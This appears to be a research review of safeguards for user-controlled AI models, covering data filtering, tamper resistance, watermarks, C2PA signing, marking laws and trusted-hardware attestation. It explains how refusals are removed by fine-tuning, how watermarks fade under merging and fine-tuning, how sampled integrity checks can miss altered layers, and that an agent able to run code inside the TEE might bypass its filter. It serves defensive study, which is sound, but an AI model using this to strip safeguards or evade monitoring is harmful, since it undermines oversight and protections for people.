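In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. Its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had become better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed, although nobody had set out to teach it that, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The skill came from security material in its general training data and from security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Moonshot removed security-related data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

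The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each had up to three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working exploit. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for the other version.

The model therefore failed twice as often, but it still solved four out of five tasks. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of them, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement from K3 to the unfiltered version, but it moved K3.1 Pro from above to below DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of avoiding pushing the limits of cyber capability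 with an open release, and the company never promised a model that couldn't hack.

Filtering did much less here than in the biology experiments, and one reason may be timing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so filtering couldn't affect what K3 had learned in its original pretraining. The subject matter is probably important too. A model can be good at most things without knowing much virology, but writing an exploit draws on the same understanding of code as fixing a bug. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive and defensive skills as an open problem for data filtering. Moonshot's comparison can't separate the two explanations because it changed only the later stages of training.

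### Supplying the missing knowledge

A user can give a model information that it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, because it interferes with how the model processes the subject, whatever the source of the information. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, all the defences failed.

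They reply that someone who can find the right document for the model can also read it, so the model adds little. This seems convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so for a long project, where the hard part may be knowing which papers matter and how to combine them. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find better answers on the web than novices do, and models that know a field might likewise find better answers than models that don't. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models. If it is true, filtering would still slow down a model with a search tool.

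The other way to supply the missing knowledge is to retrain the model. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training data, and one run took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. A well-funded group could do far more retraining. Casper and colleagues estimate that even attacks with thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the need for computing power alone won't stop many people. The attacker also needs suitable text to train on, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is. It is at least a larger obstacle than it would be when removing a refusal, because a model that refuses already has the knowledge.

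### When nobody means to tamper

Owners can weaken a model's refusals by accident. In the TamperBench experiments, training on harmless text raised harmfulness scores with little loss in the models' abilities. Those scores come from the most harmful settings tried, so a typical owner would probably do less damage. However, the owner might not think to check for it.

People who run models at home are more likely to use a compressed model than to train one. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Using four bits instead of sixteen, for example, shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. Both methods change the weights that produce refusals, and someone who tests the compressed model only on ordinary questions could miss the effect on refusals.

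Casper and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which compressing models by quantization or pruning impaired their safety. They add that researchers haven't yet studied these methods as attacks on models with tamper-resistance training. TamperBench's nine kinds of tampering don't include compression. A good refusal rate for the full-size model is therefore weak evidence that the compressed version on someone's phone will refuse as reliably. The developer, or whoever made the compressed copy, would have to test it separately.

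### What developers test before release

Developers of open-weight models rarely publish tests of how their models behave after tampering. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six described some effort to make the training data safer, often in only a few sentences. None mentioned tamper-resistance training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported a tampering test. The reports on several popular image and video models mentioned neither. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have done more than they documented.

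For the gpt-oss test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as dangerous as they could. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while its performance on a general science benchmark held steady. The released model had scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them, but the altered model scored higher than human experts. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

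OpenAI then compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, another of its models, which it had placed below its High risk threshold. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests by the outside organisation SecureBio, the two scored about the same. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models in the comparison, though often only slightly. The others had not received this hostile training, so their worst-case results would have been higher than the scores reported. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model stayed below High.

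The case for release therefore depends on the model being too weak to do serious harm. If a stronger model crosses the threshold in the same test, its developer can't cite the refusals as a safeguard, because the test involves removing them.

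## Experiments on watermarks when the user runs the model

A watermark helps other people recognise a model's text later but doesn't limit what the model can write, so most people who run a model at home have less reason to remove a watermark than a refusal. But removing the watermark can be much easier, because the program that adds it usually isn't part of the model.

### How a detector counts favoured words

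Many experiments use a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before each word, the sampling program uses a secret key and the preceding text to select part of the vocabulary, called the green list. It raises the scores of the green words a little, so the model picks them more often. The list changes with the context, so readers don't see the same few words come up again and again. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green words in a text. (Real systems count tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.)

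If the green list contains a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of *T* words should have about *γT* green words. The detector turns its actual count, *Z*, into a score:

*z* = (*Z* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The bottom half of the formula is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. With half the vocabulary on the green list, an unmarked 200-word text should have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 scores about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A text with 110 scores only about 1.4, which roughly one unmarked text in eleven would match or exceed. Shorter texts score lower for the same share of green words, so a 50-word passage that is 65% green, like the text with 130, scores only about 2.1.

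Raising the scores of the green words by *δ* multiplies their odds by *e*^*δ*. If green words start with half the total probability, a *δ* of about 0.62 raises their share to 65%. But if the model gives a 99% probability to a word that isn't green, and all the alternatives are green, the same *δ* lowers that word's probability only to about 98%.

This makes computer code hard to mark. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) tested Kirchenbauer's scheme on two models with 7 billion parameters, using a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked texts. The detector caught 41% to 49% of Python samples and over 90% of texts that continued Wikipedia articles, books or scientific papers.

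### Putting the mark in the weights

On a PC, the owner chooses the sampling program. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner can leave out the watermarking step. A provider could supply its own sampling program, but the program would need the secret key. An owner who extracted the key could put the watermark on text that the model didn't write.

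Researchers try to change the weights so that ordinary sampling produces watermarked text. In watermark distillation, a method from Chenchen Gu and colleagues, the developer trains the released model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself. The model learns to give higher probabilities to "green" words, the ones the watermark favors, so sampling needs no extra step. Another method, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the weights. Its detector tests whether a text fits those changes better than expected by chance.

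Gloaguen and colleagues applied these methods to Llama-2-7B, then altered the model in ways ordinary users do. For each altered version, they generated 100 texts of 200 tokens and set the detector to flag 5% of unmarked texts. A detection rate near 5% therefore means the watermark is gone.

Compressing the model had little effect on either watermark. Quantization and pruning are designed to keep a model's behaviour close to the original, which helps preserve the watermark but doesn't always preserve the model's refusals.

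Merging reduced detection much more. People merge models by combining their weights, often to get the skills of two specialised versions in one model. An equal mixture of the marked model and the unmarked original cut detection from 99% to 50% for distillation and 68% for GaussMark. When the original made up 90% of the mixture, the rates were 4% and 10% respectively.

Further training on general web text also weakened the marks quickly. After 500 steps, detection fell to 35% for distillation and 48% for GaussMark. With LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, detection was still 76% for distillation and 86% for GaussMark after the same number of steps. Training on mathematics weakened the mark more in mathematical text than in general text, so an owner who specialises a model may weaken the mark most in the subject they care about.

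Gloaguen and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, pruning that removes whole rows or layers, or merging with any model other than the unmarked original. They used 100 texts per version, so a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

More training on marked text helps somewhat. A separate experiment on the much smaller GPT-2 increased this training from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion, over 200 times as much. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 84% of texts, compared with 73% with the shorter training. Repeating the longer training on a large model would be expensive.

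### Watermarks designed to survive changes

A distilled model learns the green-list rule imperfectly, while the detector still tests for the exact rule. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OpenMark, meant to close this gap. It trains a small network alongside the model to select which words to favour, so that the network can produce patterns the model is able to learn. The developer keeps the network private and uses it for detection. OpenMark also estimates which change to the weights would do most to erase the watermark, and trains the model to be less sensitive to that change.

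When a model marked with OpenMark was merged equally with the original Llama-3-8B, the detection score was 0.87, compared with 0.79 for an earlier method. This score is the probability that the detector rates a random marked text as more likely to be marked than a random unmarked one, so guessing would give 0.5. The score overstates how dependable the mark is. With false alarms on 5% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 57% of marked texts, compared with at most 34% for earlier methods. With 1% false alarms, a more realistic setting for accusing a student of cheating, it caught only 28%.

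The table shows detection rates with 5% false alarms.

| Change to the model | Gloaguen and colleagues: distillation | Gloaguen and colleagues: GaussMark | Xue and colleagues: distillation | Xue and colleagues: OpenMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Four-bit weights | 98–99% | 95–97% | 91–95% | 94–98% |
| Half the weights removed | 98–100% | 91–97% | 86–91% | 96–97% |
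| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 30% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps (Gloaguen) or 300 (Xue) | 75% | 69% | 48% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps (Gloaguen) or 1,500 (Xue) | 55% | 66% | 23% | 37% |

Distillation did worse in the experiments by Xue and colleagues, who used a newer model and different training settings, so OpenMark's numbers are comparable only with those in the column beside it. The main experiments did not include reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on general web text, or merges between specialised versions. OpenMark's detector caught 92% of unaltered texts with 1% false alarms, but 32% after another language model had paraphrased them once.

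Merging with the unmarked original is a harsh test, because a developer can keep the original private. Most merges would then combine versions that all descend from the marked model. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tested this case with German, French and mathematical versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During training, their method repeatedly mixes the current weights *θ* with the original weights *θ*₀,

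*θ*_mixed = *αθ* + (1 − *α*)*θ*₀,

with a random *α* between 0.1 and 1. It then adjusts *θ* so that the mixture produces watermarked text. With one common way of merging, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average over ordinary distillation, and by 51 in the best case.

Fine-tuning was still a serious problem. Before merging, it cut detection at a 1% false alarm rate from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% on other subjects. Merging two fine-tuned versions restored some of the lost watermark signal. Scharff and colleagues leave more aggressive merging methods, longer chains of merges and models above 8 billion parameters to future work.

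The OpenStamp method (Bakshi and colleagues, August 2026) changes only the model's final layer, which turns its internal numbers into a score for each word. The change sorts contexts into 254 groups by meaning and gives each group its own green list. A paraphrase should mostly fall into the same groups as the original text, so the detector can still recognise it. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original model. In one test, at a 1% false alarm rate, this comparison caught essentially all the marked texts, while simply counting green words caught 86%.

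On Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp's detector caught 91% of texts after another model paraphrased them, compared with 60% for distillation. Quantization to eight or four bits had no noticeable effect. After LoRA fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, the detector caught every news-style text but only 70% of answers to instructions, and on Mistral-7B it caught only 45% of such answers. These lower rates matter because people who run a chatbot mostly see answers to instructions. LoRA training on web text also weakened the watermark, but more slowly than it weakened the older watermarks.

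Bakshi and colleagues did not test whether their watermark survives pruning, or the merging and full fine-tuning that badly damaged earlier watermarks. Their method also requires the developer to keep the original weights secret, so it can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. Anyone else who wants to check a text for the watermark has to send it to the developer.

Someone who wants unmarked text can also run a model whose developer never watermarked it. The impossibility theorem suggests that they could instead remove a watermark by rewriting the output enough times. A watermark in the weights is more useful for recognising the output of people who download a model and make few changes.

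### Tracing a text and proving who owns a model

A model's developer may want to find out whether a company's chatbot runs on that model in breach of the licence. A faint mark can be enough for this, because the developer can collect many answers, unlike a reader with one suspicious email. One 200-word text with 110 green words proves very little, but a hundred such texts would have 11,000 green words out of 20,000, which gives a score of about 14.

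In *Mark Your LLM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared distilled watermarks with a mark designed only to prove ownership. They trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. The marked Llama-3-8B gave this reply to about 82% of prompts with the trigger. After further training of all its weights on a large collection of web text, the model still gave the reply far too often for chance to explain. The same training erased the distilled watermarks so completely that even pooling many texts didn't help detect them.

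The trigger mark also harmed the models' general abilities less. It is clearly the better choice for a developer who cares about licence violations, and similar marks can help to check which model a device is running. But it leaves no trace in ordinary answers, so it can't show who or what wrote a phishing email. A developer who says its open-weight model "has a watermark" could mean either kind, but only a mark in the output helps the person who receives the text.

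### Signatures from phones and cameras

A phone or camera can sign the photographs it takes, as an alternative to marking what AI generates. Most such devices follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The device computes a hash of the image and some information about its origin, then signs them with a secret key. Others can check the signature using the accompanying certificate. If someone alters the image afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

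Google (2025) added these signatures to the Pixel 10, using the phone's Titan M2 security chip. Google says in its product announcement that every photo from the Pixel Camera app gets one, and that the app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in C2PA's programme. The phone also adds a trusted timestamp, even offline, so that people can still verify a photo after the certificate expires. According to Security Affairs' *Google Pixel 10 adds C2PA to camera and Photos*, the phone uses each signing key only once, so nobody can link a person's photos through the keys.

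The owner of the device usually has no reason to remove such a signature. A news photographer, for example, wants to keep it. But a forger wants to put a valid signature on a fake image, so both the secret key and the process for choosing what to sign with it need protection.

On 27 August 2025, Nikon introduced its signing service in an update for the Z6III camera. A photographer known as Horshack showed that the camera could put a valid signature on an image that wasn't authentic. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces an email in which Nikon told customers that it had confirmed a technical issue on 4 September and suspended the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

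Revocation didn't solve the problem immediately. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) found that cameras which hadn't synchronised with Nikon's cloud service could still sign new images. Online checking tools also kept accepting images from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked. The standard's software could check for revocation, but only if the tools' operators used that feature. PetaPixel's example was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture.

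The failure affected one camera model and doesn't show that Google's design has the same flaw. Manufacturers have continued to introduce the technology. In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a signing system for two of its professional cameras (Canon, 2026).

A missing signature proves nothing about a file, because many cameras don't sign photos, signed photos can lose their signatures, and an image model on someone's PC doesn't have to sign its output. A valid signature is better evidence, but only of the file's origin, so a signed photo can still show a staged scene.

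### Legal duties to mark AI content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had a grace period that ended on 2 December (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so an open licence doesn't remove the duty to mark output. That duty applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. A company that offers the public an app built on downloaded weights has to mark the app's output. It is less clear whether the duty covers a developer that publishes only the weights. The Act also requires marks to be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", which probably leaves room for a fairly fragile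 watermark on text from an open-weight model.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet these duties. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have since judged the code adequate for showing compliance. Companies that don't sign it still have to comply with Article 50.

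California's law is narrower, applying to providers whose generative AI system has more than one million monthly users and is publicly accessible in the state. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), which amended the original law, refers to images, video and audio, so providers don't have to watermark text. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), since 2 August 2026 these providers have had to embed a hidden disclosure in the content and give users the option of a visible one. They must also offer a public detection tool.

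Under the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a provider that licenses its system to others must also require them by contract to keep the system's ability to add disclosures. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This might work well against an established company, but an anonymous PC owner can keep using the downloaded file, and the provider may never find out.

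From 1 January 2027, the law will also apply to websites that offer model weights or source code for download in California. According to Mondaq's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act*, these sites must not knowingly offer a generative AI system that fails to add the required disclosures. This could affect which image and video models people can easily find, but it won't change the copies they already have.

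## Experiments that run models and filters inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of a processor, could in principle stop an owner from retraining a model or deleting its filter. But manufacturers built the TEEs in phones for small jobs, such as checking fingerprints and guarding cryptographic keys. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a device has 10 to 32 MB of secure memory, while a language model with a billion parameters needs about 1,000 MB even when compressed. The experiments differ mainly in how much of the model researchers try to fit inside the TEE.

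### A whole model inside a phone chip's TEE

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran an entire language model in TrustZone, the TEE in many Arm-based phones. TrustZone divides a device into a normal part, which runs the usual operating system and the user's apps, and a trusted part, where a much smaller operating system runs a few trusted programs. The hardware stops the normal part from reading the trusted part's memory.

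Wang and colleagues aim to keep a company's weights secret from the people who use the phone. They assume that the attacker controls the normal operating system and all the apps, and may use other components of the device to read memory directly. They trust the chip, the small operating system and the program that runs the model. They exclude physical attacks, attacks that deduce secrets from side effects such as timing, and attacks that only stop the model from working. However, a phone's owner can do everything the assumed attacker can, and can also open the case to attack the hardware physically.

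Memory is the main obstacle. The 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B takes up about 8 GB, and phones have at most 24 GB. If the TEE kept that much for itself all the time, other apps would run short. If it instead loaded the model for each request, the user would have to wait. In a simple version of this design, loading added 11.6 seconds before the first token of the answer:

1. Starting the program that runs the model took 2.3 seconds.
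2. Setting aside the memory took up to 4.2 seconds. TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken blocks of memory, so the normal operating system first had to move other data out of the way.
3. Reading the file from storage, at about 2 GB per second, took roughly 4 seconds.
4. Decrypting it took 0.9 seconds.

After that, the main processor took another 164 seconds to work through a 512-token prompt. The phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for this kind of arithmetic, is much faster, but it normally belongs to the unprotected part of the device.

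TZ-LLM shortens the wait by loading and computing at the same time. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can prepare each layer's weights before they are needed. While the NPU computes the first layer, the main processor can decrypt the second, and the third can be loading from storage. After an answer, the TEE keeps the weights of the earliest layers if the phone has enough free memory, so the next answer can start immediately. It frees the last layers first, which also keeps the protected memory in one block. A saved copy of the program's starting state avoids most of the 2.3 seconds.

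Wang and colleagues also had to let the TEE use the NPU. The software that normally controls the NPU has about 60,000 lines of code, and any flaw in code inside the TEE could help an attacker. So they put only about 1,000 lines in the TEE, enough to start a job and detect when it ends, and left scheduling and power management to the normal operating system. Before each protected job, the TEE cuts off the normal system's control of the NPU, waits for any unprotected job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read the secure memory.

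The researchers tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 GB of memory, using four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Other programs competed for memory during the tests. On three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM reduced the wait for the first token by 76% to 91% compared with the simple design. The wait was 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average than with an unprotected model that also loaded from storage for each request, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

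Some cases were slower than those averages. For prompts of exactly 128 tokens, the first token took 22% to 55% longer. Decryption mostly overlaps with reading from storage when prompts are shorter and with computation when they are longer, but a medium prompt leaves less time for either overlap. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the extra wait was 2.5 to 3.7 times the unprotected model's time on short chat prompts, but only 8% to 21% of it on longer prompts. Keeping more layers in the secure memory would reduce the extra wait.

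These slowdowns are still far smaller than earlier estimates. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cited a slowdown of about 50 times for putting a whole model in a TEE, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) still called this impractical for state-of-the-art language models. In *AttestLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured a design that passes the model through the TEE one segment at a time. On a machine with the same kinds of processor core and as much memory as the Orange Pi, each token took 473% to 626% longer than without protection. TZ-LLM's slowdown is probably smaller mainly because it keeps all the weights in the TEE's memory until the answer is complete. This only works for models that fit in a phone's memory, and it works less well for "mixture of experts" models, because TZ-LLM loads all their weights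 even though each token uses only some of them.

Wang and colleagues did not test refusals, filters or watermarks, but their design would help protect them. Only the TEE can decrypt the model, and it checks whether anything it loads has been changed, so an owner who controlled only the normal part of the phone could not retrain the weights or alter the model's internal numbers. A provider could also put a filter or the watermarking step inside the TEE. The owner could still run a different model in the normal part of the phone.

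### Designs that protect only part of the model

Most earlier designs run part of the model in the TEE and the rest on a faster chip, usually the graphics processor (GPU), whose memory the owner can read. On the smallest devices, developers have little choice but to split the model. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) reports that a simple microcontroller has tens of kilobytes of secure memory, too little for even a compact neural network.

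Zhang, Gong and colleagues compared five such approaches, using neural networks much smaller than current language models. The designs protected one of the following:

- the last layers;
- the first layers;
- the weights with the largest values;
- a random selection of middle layers;
- only the light computations between the large multiplications, with the weights for those multiplications outside in disguised form.

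The attacker in these tests wanted a working copy of the protected model. They could see everything outside the TEE and download public models similar to the one the developer had started from. They could also query the protected model, but the number of queries was limited to less than 1% of the number of examples in its training data.

When the entire model ran inside the TEE, the attacker could learn only from the model's answers. Compared with that baseline, the attack was 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate against the partial designs and 4.24 times as accurate against a model with no protection. Partial protection therefore closed only about 10% to 15% of the gap between no protection and full protection.

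The developers of these systems trained the model first and divided it afterwards. By then, what the model had learned from private data could be spread across all its layers, so hiding a few of them left much of that information exposed. Protecting more layers helped, but the number needed varied so much between models and datasets that Zhang, Gong and colleagues found no setting that worked well for all of them. Reviewing earlier work in *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that designs that protect only certain layers directly expose the others.

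Zhang, Gong and colleagues proposed dividing the model before training. Their system, TEESlice, leaves a public model outside the TEE and keeps small additional pieces, trained on the private data, inside it. In their tests, this protected the private data and weights as well as putting the whole model inside, with less than a tenth of the overhead of other partial designs. It is a good way to protect a company's investment, but it might not protect a safeguard. If the refusals are in the additional pieces, the hardware's owner can run the public model without them. The owner would lose whatever the private training added, but someone who mainly wants a model that doesn't refuse might accept that.

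Other designs place all the large sets of weights outside but disguise them. Suppose *W* is a table of weights and *X* is the input to a layer. Computing *XW* takes most of the time, so the TEE would like to leave it to the GPU. It could add a table of random numbers, *R*, to the weights, let the GPU compute *X*(*W* + *R*), and then correct the result:

*X*(*W* + *R*) − *XR* = *XW*.

This hides the weights well, but the TEE has to compute *XR*, which is as much work as computing *XW*. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this example to explain why practical systems use disguises with a simpler structure, such as reordering the columns. The TEE can undo these with little computation, but they hide less.

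Several of these disguises have failed. The researchers who introduced the ArrowCloak scheme in 2025 had also broken earlier schemes, according to *SoK*, a review of security for AI on phones by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026). About a year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reported an attack that broke ArrowCloak. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that ArrowCloak and two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO, share a weakness that lets a device's owner build a close copy of the protected model.

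Zhou and colleagues tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and assumed that the attacker could identify and download the public model the company had adapted. That is realistic for many apps, but an attacker has much less information if the company has never released any version of its model. The researchers also proposed a stronger disguise, which on average reduced the copy's accuracy to what an attacker could achieve from the model's answers alone. But they tested it only against an attack designed for the older disguises and do not claim that it is secure in general.

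Mao and colleagues move the most work out of the TEE. In their system, Amulet, the TEE disguises the entire model once, then handles only the input and output of each request. They offer a mathematical proof, which most earlier schemes lacked, that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. The models they tested, none larger than GPT-2, took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones.

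Amulet also uses attestation. The provider's server releases the key to the model only after checking the code in the device's TEE. Mao and colleagues use this step only to protect the weights.

This focus on secrecy is typical of the field. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 defence papers published between 2019 and 2025. It classed 27 as protecting intellectual property and only three as protecting integrity (preventing unauthorised changes). Secrecy can't protect a model's safeguards if its weights are already public. To protect them, the provider would have to control which model the device runs.

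### Checking the model from inside the TEE

In *AttestLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues consider a manufacturer that sells devices with a language model already installed and wants them to run no other. The attacker is a reseller or someone else in the supply chain who replaces the model before the device reaches the customer. The model runs outside the TEE at nearly full speed, and a small program inside the TEE checks samples of the model. The same check could in principle stop a device from running a model that someone had retrained to stop refusing requests.

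The manufacturer first adjusts the weights slightly to give each layer a hidden signature, averaging 20 bits. Unlike the watermarks in generated text, this signature can't be found in the model's answers. To read it, the TEE feeds secret test inputs into the layer and combines the output with a secret table of numbers. A check then works as follows:

1. A timer in the TEE starts a check after every 100 tokens, or at another interval that the manufacturer chooses.
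2. The TEE picks a few layers at random, and the device copies them into protected memory.
3. The TEE runs the secret test inputs through these layers and reads their signatures.
4. If even one bit is wrong, the device stops the model and resets.

Someone might try to cheat by keeping the approved model in memory for the checks while using another one to answer questions. To prevent this, a hypervisor (a layer of software beneath the operating system) monitors the memory that holds the running model and blocks the model if anything in that memory changes.

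Since each check covers only some of the layers, a changed layer can escape for a while. Suppose a model has *L* layers, someone has changed *t* of them, and each round checks *k*. The probability that the change escapes *r* rounds is

*P* = [C(*L* − *t*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*)]^*r*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The top of the fraction counts the selections that contain no changed layer, and the bottom counts all possible selections. For Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the researchers checked four per round. If four layers have changed, then 20,475 of the 35,960 possible selections miss them all, so the change escapes one round with probability 0.57. The table gives the probability of escape for different numbers of changed layers and rounds.

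| Layers changed | 1 round (100 tokens) | 3 rounds (300 tokens) | 10 rounds (1,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.004 |

The last figure in the bottom row, which the researchers emphasise, is small, but a change to a single layer has about a one in four chance of going undetected in a conversation of 1,000 tokens. It takes 35 rounds to bring that below 1%. Even a successful check may come too late, because the user has already read the tokens produced before it. This matters little to a manufacturer that wants to stop resellers from selling thousands of altered devices, but it matters more if one answer could do serious harm.

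The formula also assumes that a changed layer always fails its check. To test this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues retrained Llama3-8B on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations used to study toxic language. When they retrained four layers, only those four failed, and when they retrained the whole model, every layer failed. These results fit the assumption, but they cover one model and one kind of training, and don't show that smaller edits would always damage a signature.

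Across six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, the check made each token take 8% to 9% longer on average and increased energy use by about 7%. The signatures had almost no effect on the quality of the models' text, and every layer of every approved model passed the check.

For safeguards on user-controlled hardware, the main weakness is that the researchers trust the operating system to report correctly which parts of memory hold the model. This may be reasonable when the attacker is a reseller and the device verifies its system software each time it starts. But the owner of a PC can usually install a different operating system, and the published results don't show what the check would catch then.

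A working version would also limit what honest owners can do. The check rejects any change to the model, so it would block someone who fine-tunes it to write better Welsh as well as someone who removes its refusals. The manufacturer would have to approve and sign every new version.

### Proving that a filter ran

A TEE can also hold the program that applies a filter. If the filter and the model run elsewhere, the TEE needs much less memory. Jin and colleagues' proof-of-guardrail system works this way and gives users a signed statement that the developer applied the advertised filter.

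Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on chat platforms, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. The program ran in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. They then simulated a dishonest developer in three ways:

| Simulated tampering | Detected |
|---|---|
| Changing a line of the filter's code | 10 of 10 |
| Changing a random byte of the signed statement | 100 of 100 |
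| Changing the answer after the TEE had signed it | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the researchers put the system together correctly. They provide little evidence of how well it would withstand a skilled attacker, because any sound signature scheme should catch all three changes, and none of the tests attacked the TEE itself.

Running in the TEE made the filters and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower, and signing a statement added about a tenth of a second. These delays are acceptable for a chatbot. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour to rent, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the same agent (about 1 cent), because all the supporting software has to fit in the TEE's memory. A company that needs its customers' trust could easily afford the higher price.

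The filter's accuracy is a bigger problem. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an open-weight model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe. In their test on ToxicChat, it caught 54% of the unsafe text, and 41% of its alarms were false, giving an F1 score of 0.56 for unsafe text. They therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as a proof of safety. The same system would work with a better filter, but users would have to know which filters are good, and the researchers expect most people to rely on experts for that.

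In the experiment, Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, and the program in the TEE sent it the text. The signed statement therefore proves that the program requested a verdict and acted on it, but not that the company ran the right model. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust that company. The agent must also be unable to run its own commands inside the TEE, where it might get around the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to supply only text instructions for the agent and no executable code.

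This experiment ran in a data centre, and the user checked the developer. To enforce a filter on a phone, the provider would have to check the user's device, and offline use would require the filter to run on that device. The version of Llama Guard in the experiment has 8 billion parameters, so with 8-bit weights it would need about 8 GB, as much as the model that was hard to fit into memory with TZ-LLM. A smaller filter would be more practical, but it might correctly interpret fewer of the prompts that the main model can follow.

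Developers would also have to build much of the supporting software themselves. Huang and colleagues conclude that phones still lack widely adopted tools for running AI models in a TEE. Such tools would need to support many model formats, AI frameworks and kinds of processor.

An app can check its model without a trusted execution environment, and this approach is much easier to add to existing products. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a tool that makes an Android app verify its model at startup and makes the model give useless answers in any other app. It worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of about half a second to the model's startup. But the checking code is part of the app, so the phone's owner can analyse and change it.

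## How protected hardware and attestation hold up when the owner is the attacker

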